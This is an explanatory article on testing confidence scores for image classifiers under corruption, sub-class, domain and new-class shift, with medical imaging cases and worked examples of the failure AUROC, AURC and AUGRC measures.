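# Testing confidence scores for image classifiers under image corruption, sub-class shift and domain shift

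## What confidence scores are for, and how images can differ from the training data

An image classifier is a program that learns from a collection of labelled examples to give each image one label from a fixed list. All classifiers make mistakes, and a label alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A common remedy is to give each prediction a confidence score, a number that should be high when the prediction is correct and low when it is wrong. Predictions that reach a chosen threshold are accepted automatically, and a person checks the rest. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces this "reject option" back to work by Chow in 1957.

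Skin cancer screening is one example. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) pooled four public collections of dermoscopy images (close-up photographs of skin lesions) and trained a classifier to label each lesion benign or malignant. In a clinic, such a system would issue labels with high confidence scores and refer lesions with low scores to a dermatologist. The referrals matter as much as the labels, because mislabeling a melanoma as benign does little harm if a doctor examines it anyway.

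### From score to decision

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the system as a pair of functions. The classifier m assigns a label to an image x, and the confidence score g assigns the image a number. The system returns m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold, and otherwise filters the case out, which in the clinic means a referral. A prediction is a failure when its label differs from the true one.

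Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 lesion photographs correctly. At a certain threshold, the system accepts 850 predictions, of which 15 are wrong. These 15 are silent failures, because their scores are high enough that no doctor checks them. The dermatologist receives the other 150 images, of which 45 were labelled wrongly and 105 were labelled correctly but held back unnecessarily. A higher threshold might cut the silent failures to 4 but send the dermatologist 400 images. Coverage is the fraction of predictions that the system accepts, which is 85 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

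Papers label accepted failures differently, which matters when comparing published tables or code. Jaeger and colleagues count an accepted failure as a false positive in their equations, while Bungert and colleagues, from the same research group, call it a false negative. The term "silent failure" avoids this ambiguity.

Thresholding uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that 90 per cent of such predictions are right, and a distance or a raw network output can serve as the score instead of a probability. The threshold has to be set using labelled images. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method in which the user chooses a tolerable error rate and the classifier rejects as many images as it must to meet it. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9 per cent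 probability that the true label would be missing from the classifier's five best guesses at most 2 per cent of the time, at a coverage of almost 60 per cent.

That guarantee depends on the new images resembling those used to set the threshold. Jaeger and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, with a tolerated error of 15 per cent. The guarantee held on the unshifted test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training images, but began to fail once they corrupted the images.

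### The scores that recur

Most scores start from something the classifier already computes. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The softmax baseline is the highest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), but warned that the probability is misleading in isolation and listed the average probability on wrong predictions to show this. The score can still be useful for sorting predictions.

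Predictive entropy uses all the class probabilities, not just the largest. It is −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes, and it grows as the probability spreads out, so its negative serves as the confidence score. With only two classes, one probability determines the other, so entropy and the softmax baseline rank all images identically. Bungert and colleagues report identical figures for both scores on skin lesions.

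The maximum logit is the highest raw output before the softmax. Jaeger and colleagues took it from Vaze and colleagues, who argue that the softmax cancels out the size of the features and so loses some information about whether an image belongs to a known class.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times (50 in the study by Jaeger and colleagues), each time with a random part of the network switched off, and averages the outputs. It then computes a softmax or entropy score from the average. Averaging can change the predicted label, so the same classifier may misclassify different images depending on whether it uses Monte Carlo dropout.

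Some confidence scores require additional training. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière et al., 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a small second network on top of a trained, frozen classifier. It learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. This probability would be an ideal score if the true class were known at the time of use. With two classes, it is above one half for every correct prediction and below one half for every failure. A later paper on the method, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making the second network deeper made no difference.

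DeepGamblers (Liu and colleagues, *Deep Gamblers*, 2019) gives the classifier an extra output for abstaining and treats it during training as a gambler who must split a budget between bets and savings. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the acceptance rule as o · max p > p(abstain), where max p is the highest class probability and o is a reward set by the developer. DeVries and Taylor (2018) instead train the classifier to output a separate confidence value alongside the class probabilities.

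The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal feature space, allowing for how widely the features normally vary. A large distance means low confidence. Because the distance measures unfamiliarity, an odd-looking lesion can get a low confidence score even when the classifier labels it correctly.

### Where failures come from

Classifiers can fail even on unshifted images, and Jaeger and colleagues name missing evidence in the image and a poorly fitted model among the causes. Bungert and colleagues found one severe case among their skin lesions, a confident failure deep inside the cluster of benign lesions in feature space. They suspected either a lesion type with too few training examples or a wrong label. Wrong labels should concern anyone who builds a test, because in practice a failure is a prediction that disagrees with the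 recorded label, even if that label is wrong.

Classifiers can also fail under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training images and the images they are given later. In three kinds of shift, the correct answer is still among the classes the classifier can predict.

Corruption shift lowers the quality of an image without changing the scene it shows. Bungert and colleagues applied motion blur, Gaussian noise, elastic distortion and brightness changes to their images. In one example, brightening an image of a malignant lesion made the skin look lighter and smoother, as benign lesions tend to look, and the classifier labelled the lesion benign.

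Sub-class shift occurs when test images show a variant of a known class that was absent from the training data. To create this shift, the same researchers excluded two kinds of lesion from the training images, benign "keratosis-like" lesions and actinic keratosis, which their labels count as malignant. The unseen benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, much like the malignant lesions in the training set, and the classifier misclassified some of them with high confidence.

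Domain shift occurs when images of known classes are recorded under new conditions. To test this, all the images from one hospital, either Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center or Hospital Clínic Barcelona, were held out of training and used as the test set.

These shifts differed greatly in difficulty. Bungert and colleagues report the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages. For the softmax baseline, it was 0.54 per cent on unshifted skin images, 0.91 per cent under corruption and 0.80 per cent on images from the new hospitals. On the unseen lesion types it was 49.3 per cent, about the same as random guessing between two classes. That last figure rests on a single choice of lesion types, so it should not be taken as typical of sub-class shift. In the same study's test on lung nodules in CT scans, unseen variants raised the error rate from 6.7 to 12.1 per cent.

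Under new-class shift, the correct class is not one the classifier can choose, so every prediction is a failure. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that knows only apes and bears. A meerkat is a "near" case, an unknown object in a familiar setting, and a house number is a "far" one. For the lesion classifier, a tattoo might count as near, and a house number would still be far. The skin-lesion benchmark contains no images from new classes.

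Whether an image belongs to an unseen variant or a new class depends on the classifier's list of labels. Actinic keratosis is an unseen variant for a classifier that labels lesions "benign" or "malignant". If the classifier instead labels lesions by type and has no label for actinic keratosis, the same image belongs to a new class, and any label the classifier assigns will be wrong.

### Competing names

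"Subpopulation shift" is the term most likely to mislead, because two papers use it differently. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses it for variants that are absent from training, such as when a classifier that has seen only poodles and terriers must recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a test in which every group appears in the training data and only the proportions change. *WILDS* classifies new hospitals and new wildlife cameras as "domain generalization".

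Jaeger and colleagues noticed this clash and chose "sub-class shift" instead, but they used the new term for domain shift too. Their "sub-class" results therefore include tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital as well as unseen kinds of mammal and appliance. A reader who wants to know how well a score works on images from a new hospital has to use the dataset names to find the relevant results.

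Medical papers have their own terms for these shifts, largely from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which distinguishes the patient's anatomy from the image of it. In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner, resolution or protocol has changed. In a manifestation shift, the same diagnosis appears differently in the body. Bungert and colleagues use both terms but limit manifestation shift to variants not seen in training, whereas the original definition would also include a changed mix of familiar variants.

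Acquisition shift and manifestation shift can be hard to separate in a real dataset. Some malignant lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training images. The brightness could come from the camera, but the size and shape may well be properties of the lesions themselves. In that case, this "acquisition shift" is partly a manifestation shift, and we can't tell how much without photographs of the same lesions from both sources. In practice, domain shift therefore has to include everything that changes with the site.

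The narrow senses, with their equivalents, are these:

| Term | Meaning | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption shift | The same scene in a degraded image | "Data corruptions" (Santurkar and colleagues) |
| Sub-class shift | Unseen variants of a known class | "Subpopulation shift" (Santurkar and colleagues); "manifestation shift" (Bungert and colleagues); part of "sub-class shift" (Jaeger and colleagues) |
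| Domain shift | Known classes recorded under new conditions | "Acquisition shift" (Castro and colleagues); "domain generalization" (Koh and colleagues); part of "sub-class shift" (Jaeger and colleagues) |
| New-class shift | Classes absent from the label list | "Near" and "far" out-of-distribution images |
| Changed frequencies | Familiar classes or groups in new proportions | "Subpopulation shift" (Koh and colleagues); "prevalence shift", for classes only (Castro and colleagues) |

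Jaeger and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any shift in which the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes, whereas Castro and colleagues use it only for differences between patient populations, such as in age or diet.

Unlike the shifts in the other rows, changed frequencies need not make any single image look new, so they are easy to overlook. Castro and colleagues point out that patients go for a biopsy only when a lesion already looks suspicious, so a collection with biopsy-confirmed labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general. A classifier trained on such a collection and then used to screen the general public faces a shift from the start, even with the same camera.

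Researchers who study robustness, meaning how well a classifier's accuracy survives a shift, have worked with these different kinds of shift for years. They use separate benchmarks for corruption, for unseen variants and for new hospitals and cameras because, as Koh and colleagues note, a classifier can withstand corruption and still do badly on images from another dataset. Santurkar and colleagues do not expect any single benchmark to be comprehensive. Tests of confidence scores have mostly used a much smaller range of images. Accuracy figures from the robustness benchmarks cannot replace wider tests of the scores, because a classifier and its score can go wrong separately. One shift might double the failures but leave them all with low scores, so that the dermatologist reviews more images but no melanoma is missed. Another might add only a few failures but give them all high scores.

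## Finding out which shifts cause failures in use

Before choosing test images, a benchmark builder needs a list of the shifts that will occur when the classifier is in use. Without one, the builder may test only shifts that are easy to produce, such as blur added to existing images. Published accounts of failures are a good starting point, although most come from tests on stored images and few from systems in daily use.

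### Failures on record

Google developed its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can lead to blindness, using retinal scans of patients in the United States and India. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. According to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), the system could not handle the clinics' low-quality images because it had been trained on high-quality images from the lab. The technology site TechRecipe reports second-hand that the system could not diagnose more than a fifth of the images.

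When the system cannot grade an image, nobody receives a wrong label, so the failure is not silent. But coverage falls, and somebody still has to examine the patient. The case is also hard to assign to one kind of shift. The poor photographs suggest corruption, but the clinics and patients were also new, so blurring American photographs would reproduce only part of the problem.

The most detailed figures on moving a classifier between hospitals are for pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) simulated a screening task using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. This AUC rates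 the classifier, not its confidence score. A classifier trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the drop seems to come from the classifier's use of the hospital as a clue to pneumonia, rather than from the move to a new site. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could recognise the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Within a single hospital, where this clue is useless, the same classifier scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both lower than its result in Indiana.

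Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which only the pneumonia rate differed between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the classifier performed about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. With a tenfold difference, it improved on the internal test but not in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.745 to 0.885). Even so, benchmark builders should be wary of an unshifted test set that pools several hospitals, because it can make a classifier look better than it is at any one of them.

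Classifiers can also do badly on a variant that nobody has labelled separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a chest X-ray classifier that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones. The overall AUC mostly reflected patients already receiving treatment, because 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

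The same researchers found smaller gaps in a hip-fracture classifier, which detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. There is no evidence that the variants in these examples were missing from the training data, so the examples are not sub-class shift in the narrow sense. An emergency department where most patients have not yet had a drain would see a different kind of shift, a change in how often each variant occurs.

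*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports that models performed worse on data from outside Duke University. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection, iCAD. The Emory patients were also younger than those at Duke, and the iCAD patients were older, so the drop has no single explanation. The iCAD collection has only two benign masses, too few to estimate reliably how often a model raises a false alarm.

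*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examines a mammogram classifier's performance by type of finding. The classifier was more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. In cancer pathology, the review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026) describes confident misclassification of tumour variants and of tissue altered by treatment. People often find such errors only when they check the results by tumour type, treatment or scanner.

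### Two ways to describe a shift

Most of these cases involve several changes at once. Two frameworks help to take them apart, and they support different decisions.

Castro and colleagues start from how an image and its label come about. A patient has an anatomy Z, a device turns it into an image X, and the image has a label Y. The analysis depends on whether the image causes the label. When a doctor calls a lesion "suspicious" by eye, editing the photograph could change the label, so it does. A biopsy result would stay the same however anyone edited the photograph, and in that case the disease causes the appearance of the image. For biopsy labels, the joint distribution has three factors:

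P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(X | Z)

Each factor can change separately. A change in P(Y) is prevalence shift, a change in P(Z | Y) is manifestation shift, and a change in P(X | Z) is acquisition shift. For labels that people assign by looking at the image, the factors are P(Z), P(X | Z) and P(Y | X). A change in P(Z) is population shift, in which the patients differ. A change in P(Y | X) is annotation shift, in which doctors at two sites label the same image differently.

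This account helps a benchmark builder decide what to collect. Images of the same patients from two devices differ only in P(X | Z), so they isolate the effect of the device. If two hospitals use different grading scales, someone has to relabel the images before the test, or disagreements between doctors will count as classifier failures.

The builder should also find out which images the developers left out of the training set. Castro and colleagues point out that excluding noisy or low-contrast images has much the same effect as an acquisition shift, because the classifier is later used on images like those that quality control removed. The trouble in Thailand followed this pattern, as the classifier was trained on high-quality images and then used on poor ones in the clinics.

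Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each image by a set of attributes. One attribute is the label, and others might be the hospital or the location of a wildlife camera. A shift is a change in how often the values occur, alone or together, while the process that turns a set of values into an image stays the same. They study three cases:

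- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with the label in training but not later. The link between hospital and pneumonia in the pooled X-rays is an example.
- In low-data drift, the training set contains few images with a certain value of the attribute, and later images contain many more.
- In unseen data shift, the training set contains none: p_train(a = v) = 0 but p_test(a = v) > 0, where v is a value of attribute a. The training set must still include several other values, so that the classifier can learn which differences to ignore.

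Here the tester decides how many training images to include from each site or variant, and whether to let a site or variant be associated with one class. The same test images can therefore be used for three different tests, depending on the training set.

The choice of attribute matters too. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models on six datasets and found no method that was best throughout. On dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, every method predicted colour perfectly for new shapes, but predicting shape in new colours was harder. Training first on ImageNet helped most on the artificial datasets but was not the best choice for tissue slides or wildlife photographs. These results concern accuracy, not confidence scores, but they are a reason not to rely on artificial images alone.

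The attribute framework treats an unseen hospital and an unseen lesion type as the same kind of shift, since each is a new value of some attribute. The causal account distinguishes them because the lesion type is a property of the patient, while the hospital's camera is part of how the image was recorded. Both are therefore useful for building a benchmark. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the three cases and, when building each one separately, keeps all other attributes evenly distributed. A real move between hospitals will rarely keep them so.

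### Sorting a logged failure

Both frameworks describe collections of images, whereas a clinic's log lists failures one at a time. Once someone has confirmed that the recorded label is right, four questions sort a failure into the kinds of shift defined earlier:

1. Can any label on the classifier's list be correct? If not, the failure belongs to new-class shift and the sorting ends.
2. Is the object a variant that was absent from the training data? If so, record sub-class shift.
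3. Did the image come from a site, device or protocol that was absent from the training data? If so, record domain shift.
4. Is the image worse than the same device normally produces? If so, record corruption shift.

For a single failure, the answer to more than one of the last three questions can be "yes", and the log should include every such answer. The comparison in the fourth question is with the same device because a new camera may normally produce softer pictures, which is a domain shift and not a fault in the image.

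As an invented example, suppose a skin clinic uses a classifier that labels lesions benign or malignant. Its training images show common moles, melanomas and basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer), all from the clinic's own camera A. The clinic later begins to receive images from a second hospital, which uses camera B and has older patients. The log contains ten failures:

| Logged failure | Source | Result |
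|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, sharp image | Clinic, camera A | No shift found |
| Common mole, blurred by movement | Clinic, camera A | Corruption shift |
| Actinic keratosis, which the labels count as malignant | Clinic, camera A | Sub-class shift |
| Blue naevus, an uncommon benign mole | Clinic, camera A | Sub-class shift |
| Tattoo with no lesion in the picture | Clinic, camera A | New-class shift |
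| Melanoma on a patient aged 45 | Hospital, camera B | Domain shift |
| Basal cell carcinoma on a patient aged 88 with sun-damaged skin | Hospital, camera B | Domain shift; camera and patients both differ |
| Actinic keratosis, sharp image | Hospital, camera B | Sub-class and domain shift |
| Common mole, smeared lens | Hospital, camera B | Domain and corruption shift |
| Common mole that the hospital records as malignant because a surgeon removed it | Hospital, camera B | Wrong label; correct it and check again |

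The error on the sharp melanoma image from camera A may be of a kind that also occurs on the unshifted test set. It could also reflect a change in how common each type of lesion is, but the clinic cannot tell that from a single image. It would have to compare the mix of lesions it sees now with the mix in the training data.

The error on the 88-year-old's basal cell carcinoma is harder to explain, because both the camera and the patient's skin differ from the training data. If the clinic photographs the same lesion with camera A and the classifier gets it right, the camera is probably responsible. If the clinic can't take the second photograph, it can make a rough comparison using elderly patients from its own records.

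Castro and colleagues describe a similar problem with prostate scans. A research team trains a model on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of younger men, and then uses it with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners on a population with a different mix of ages. Image quality changes, and so do the size and appearance of the prostate. Castro and colleagues warn that when these changes occur together, a model can treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

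Mixed cases also affect the totals. If the clinic kept only the first "yes" for each failure, it would count three sub-class shifts, three domain shifts and one corruption. If it also asked the last three questions in reverse order, it would count two sub-class shifts, three domain shifts and two corruptions. Keeping every "yes" stops the totals from depending on the order of the questions and shows the builder which shifts to test together.

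A more serious problem is that the log misses silent failures, because dermatologists see only the referred images. The clinic therefore has to send a random sample of accepted images for review as well. In a Thai screening study of 7,651 patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure.

The clinic also needs to record correct predictions. Five failures from camera B would be alarming among 50 images and unremarkable among 5,000.

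### What metadata can and cannot supply

The clinic needs metadata about each image, such as its site, device and lesion type, to answer the questions about variants and recording conditions. Separate fields are better than one combined field. If the clinic records only "second hospital", it can't tell whether the camera or the patients caused the failures, but if it also records the device, it can look for images that camera B took elsewhere. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) likewise calls for test sets to have metadata that identify subsets such as patient groups and scanners.

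Some causes of failure are not recorded in the metadata. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures in medical imaging do not always match the metadata that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that sorting images by recorded categories misses differences in the image signal that clinical logs leave out. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) gives two examples, image quality and the presence of other diseases. Performance fell considerably in simulated shifts of both, but clinics may not routinely assess either.

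Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare several ways to find subsets that are missing from the metadata. Experts can draw up a fuller list of subtypes in advance and label the test images with them, but they will miss any subtype they haven't thought of. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains, but may miss rare subtypes.

The remaining option is to group the images automatically by their features inside the network and then compare error rates between groups. On the pneumothorax cases, this gave one group with many errors, in which 17 per cent of images showed a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84 per cent did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known subtypes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training tends to make a network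 ignore irrelevant variation, so its features may not reveal a difference between scanners. A person still has to look at each group and decide what its images have in common.

### What a test for shift can show

A statistical test can compare new, unlabeled images with images from the training distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried many versions of such a test on small photographs and handwritten digits. The version that worked best overall uses the classifier's softmax probabilities. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's probability in the two sets. To limit false alarms from running one test for each of K classes, the method reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the significance level (0.05 in these experiments).

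A positive result shows that the two sets differ, but not that the classifier makes more mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects, by viewing angle. One set showed each object from 0 to 175 degrees and the other from 180 to 355. The test detected the difference, yet the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had assumed that the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not reduce accuracy.

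A negative result is also weak evidence, especially when few of the images have changed. When the researchers altered all the new images, the test detected the shift in 61 per cent of trials with 50 images and 86 per cent with 10,000. When they altered only a tenth of the images, it detected the shift in 24 and 66 per cent of trials. A rare lesion type at an otherwise familiar clinic would be at least as hard to detect.

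If the classifier labels an unfamiliar malignant lesion benign with high confidence, its softmax probabilities may look just like those of an ordinary benign lesion. A test based on those probabilities could then miss the silent failures that matter most. The experiments did not examine this directly, but it is a reason not to treat a negative test result as proof of safety.

Someone has to label some of the new images to find out whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then labelling the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier often gets these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than labelling every image. A person can also look at the selected images to see what has changed, which helps identify the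 kind of shift. The test itself does not identify the kind of shift, and because it compares whole collections of images, it can't be used to decide whether to accept an individual prediction.

### How often each shift causes failures

Bungert and colleagues write that failures occur mostly when the images in use differ from the training images. But they built the shifts in their benchmark themselves, so their results show how much harm a given shift can do, not how often it happens. In the field cases, Zech and colleagues compare hospitals and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare subsets of stored images, but neither study counts a working system's failures by kind of shift. Wiles and colleagues consider even identifying the shift in a given application an open problem.

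These studies therefore give no basis for weighting one shift more heavily than another. Weighting all shifts equally is also a choice, and averaging over test sets gives the most weight to the shift with the most test sets. A log that includes a random sample of accepted predictions can provide weights for one clinic, but they will go out of date when the clinic buys a new camera or its patients change. Without such a log, the builder should report each shift separately so that readers can apply the proportions they expect at their own site.

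## What to score: failures or outliers, and with which measure

The builder of the test has to decide whether a confidence score should detect failures or outliers. In failure detection, a good score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. In out-of-distribution detection, it separates shifted images from unshifted ones, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. The two goals overlap, but a score can do well at one and badly at the other.

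### Wrong predictions or unusual images

Jaeger and colleagues compare the two goals using eight images and a classifier that can answer only "ape" or "bear". The table below follows their example, but the details of the first four images and all the predictions are invented. An outlier is an image from outside the training distribution.

| Image | Prediction | Outlier? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
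| 1. Familiar kind of bear, clear photograph | Bear | No | No |
| 2. Familiar kind of ape, seen from behind | Bear | No | Yes |
| 3. Familiar kind of bear in light fog | Bear | Debatable | No |
| 4. Familiar kind of bear under heavy noise | Ape | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Ape of a kind absent from training | Ape | Debatable | No |
| 6. Another ape of a kind absent from training | Bear | Debatable | Yes |
| 7. Meerkat | Bear | Yes | Yes |
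| 8. House number | Ape | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the builder counts the debatable images as outliers. A perfect outlier detector then accepts images 1 and 2 and rejects the other six. It accepts the ape that the classifier called a bear, and it needlessly sends two correct predictions (images 3 and 5) to a person. If it gives all accepted images one high score and all rejected images one low score, its failure AUROC is only 0.57, counting ties as half. A perfect failure detector accepts images 1, 3 and 5 and makes no silent failures, but its outlier AUROC is only 0.58.

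If the builder instead decides that light fog and new kinds of ape are normal variation, the perfect outlier detector for the same classifier accepts five images, two of which are failures. Jaeger and colleagues object to the outlier label partly because people can disagree about how much change makes an image an outlier when the correct answer is still on the list of labels.

Their main objection is that most papers on out-of-distribution detection state the aim of preventing a trained classifier's errors, but then test whether a method detects shifted images. The results can mislead when a shift does not cause errors. In the COIL-100 experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, for example, new viewing angles did not reduce accuracy, so a detector that rejected every shifted image would have prevented few errors while greatly reducing coverage. Jaeger and colleagues do accept the outlier label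 for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to check.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the same methods on different grounds. They argue that an ordinary classifier cannot reliably reveal whether an image comes from another distribution. The softmax baseline fails when an image from a new class gets a confident label, and the Mahalanobis distance fails when such an image has ordinary-looking features.

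To show this, they trained a small network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They also examined ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. These images are unshifted, but classifiers' predictions on them are uncertain, and scores that measure this uncertainty separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

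The dog result is also a problem for failure detection, because every dog counts as a failure. Low confidence on crowded photographs, however, can be correct for failure detection, because the classifier may well name a different object from the one in the recorded label.

Li and colleagues ask developers to decide whether the classifier should cope with a shift or detect it, rather than proposing failure labels as the remedy. For noisy images or images from a new hospital, they often prefer coping. The two aims can conflict. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers, improved detection of most new classes. But it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on shifted images from known classes.

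### When the class is new

Recognising unseen classes can also be a task of its own. ImageNet-OOD, a 2024 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, separates new classes from changes that leave the label unchanged, so a method cannot succeed merely by detecting a different style of photograph. One argument for this separation is that the two problems need different remedies. A dermatologist can correct an occasional wrong label, but if images of an unlisted disease keep arriving, the developer has to add a class and retrain the classifier.

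Adding a general "anything else" class in advance has limited use. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outliers because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A benchmark can therefore test for new classes as well as failures. For corruption, sub-class and domain shift, though, the failure label is the better choice whenever the purpose is to decide which predictions a person should check. A correct prediction on a shifted image is a success for that purpose, but accepting it would count as a mistake under the outlier label.

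Under new-class shift, every shifted image is both an outlier and a failure, so the two labels differ only for unshifted images that the classifier gets wrong. The usual out-of-distribution protocol treats high confidence as correct on all unshifted images, so a confidence score does better if it is high on these failures too. Treating them as failures would fix this, but the result would then mix the detection of new classes with the detection of ordinary mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore remove misclassified unshifted images from the new-class test. The ordinary unshifted test already covers them.

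The removal can change the ranking considerably. On wildlife-camera images with some classes held out of training, the DeepGamblers score ranked first of twelve under the usual protocol and eighth after the removal.

The classifier's accuracy still has some influence after the misclassified unshifted images are removed. In one test, a small network labelled 94.3 per cent of 9,000 unshifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, which leaves about 8,490. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 images added as new classes, 45.9 per cent of the remaining predictions are correct. With a larger network that has 98.8 per cent accuracy, about 8,890 unshifted images remain and the figure rises to 47.1 per cent.

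The number of new-class images matters much more. If the builder instead adds 26,032 house numbers from the SVHN collection to the small network's test, only 24.6 per cent of predictions are correct. The AURC for predictive entropy worsens from 0.225 to 0.427, even though entropy separates the house numbers from familiar images better than it separates the CIFAR-100 images, with a failure AUROC of 0.964 against 0.920. AURC values from two new-class tests are therefore hard to compare unless the tests contain the same proportion of new-class images.

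### Three measures on ten predictions

Failure AUROC compares every correct prediction with every failure:

failure AUROC = (pairs in which the correct prediction has the higher score + ½ × tied pairs) / (correct predictions × failures)

A value of 1 means that every correct prediction outranks every failure, and random scores give about ½.

For the other two measures, sort the N predictions from the highest confidence score to the lowest. Let F(k) be the number of failures among the first k, with F(0) = 0. If the system accepts those k predictions, F(k)/k is the error rate among accepted predictions, known as selective risk. AURC is its average over all coverages:

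AURC = (1/N) · Σ F(k)/k, for k = 1 to N

AUGRC comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It divides the silent failures by all N predictions, including those that the system holds back. They call F(k)/N the generalised risk, and AUGRC is the area under its curve as coverage goes from 0 to 1:

AUGRC = (1/N) · Σ [F(k−1) + F(k)]/(2N), for k = 1 to N

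Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten images right, and two confidence scores, A and B, each rank the ten predictions from most to least confident. Score A ranks the three failures first, ninth and tenth, while score B ranks them fourth, sixth and eighth.

| Accepted (k) | A: prediction in place k | A: F(k) | A: F(k)/k | B: prediction in place k | B: F(k) | B: F(k)/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
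| 1 | Wrong | 1 | 1.000 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 1 | 0.500 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Correct | 1 | 0.333 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Correct | 1 | 0.250 | Wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | Correct | 1 | 0.200 | Correct | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | Correct | 1 | 0.167 | Wrong | 2 | 0.333 |
| 7 | Correct | 1 | 0.143 | Correct | 2 | 0.286 |
| 8 | Correct | 1 | 0.125 | Wrong | 3 | 0.375 |
| 9 | Wrong | 2 | 0.222 | Correct | 3 | 0.333 |
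| 10 | Wrong | 3 | 0.300 | Correct | 3 | 0.300 |

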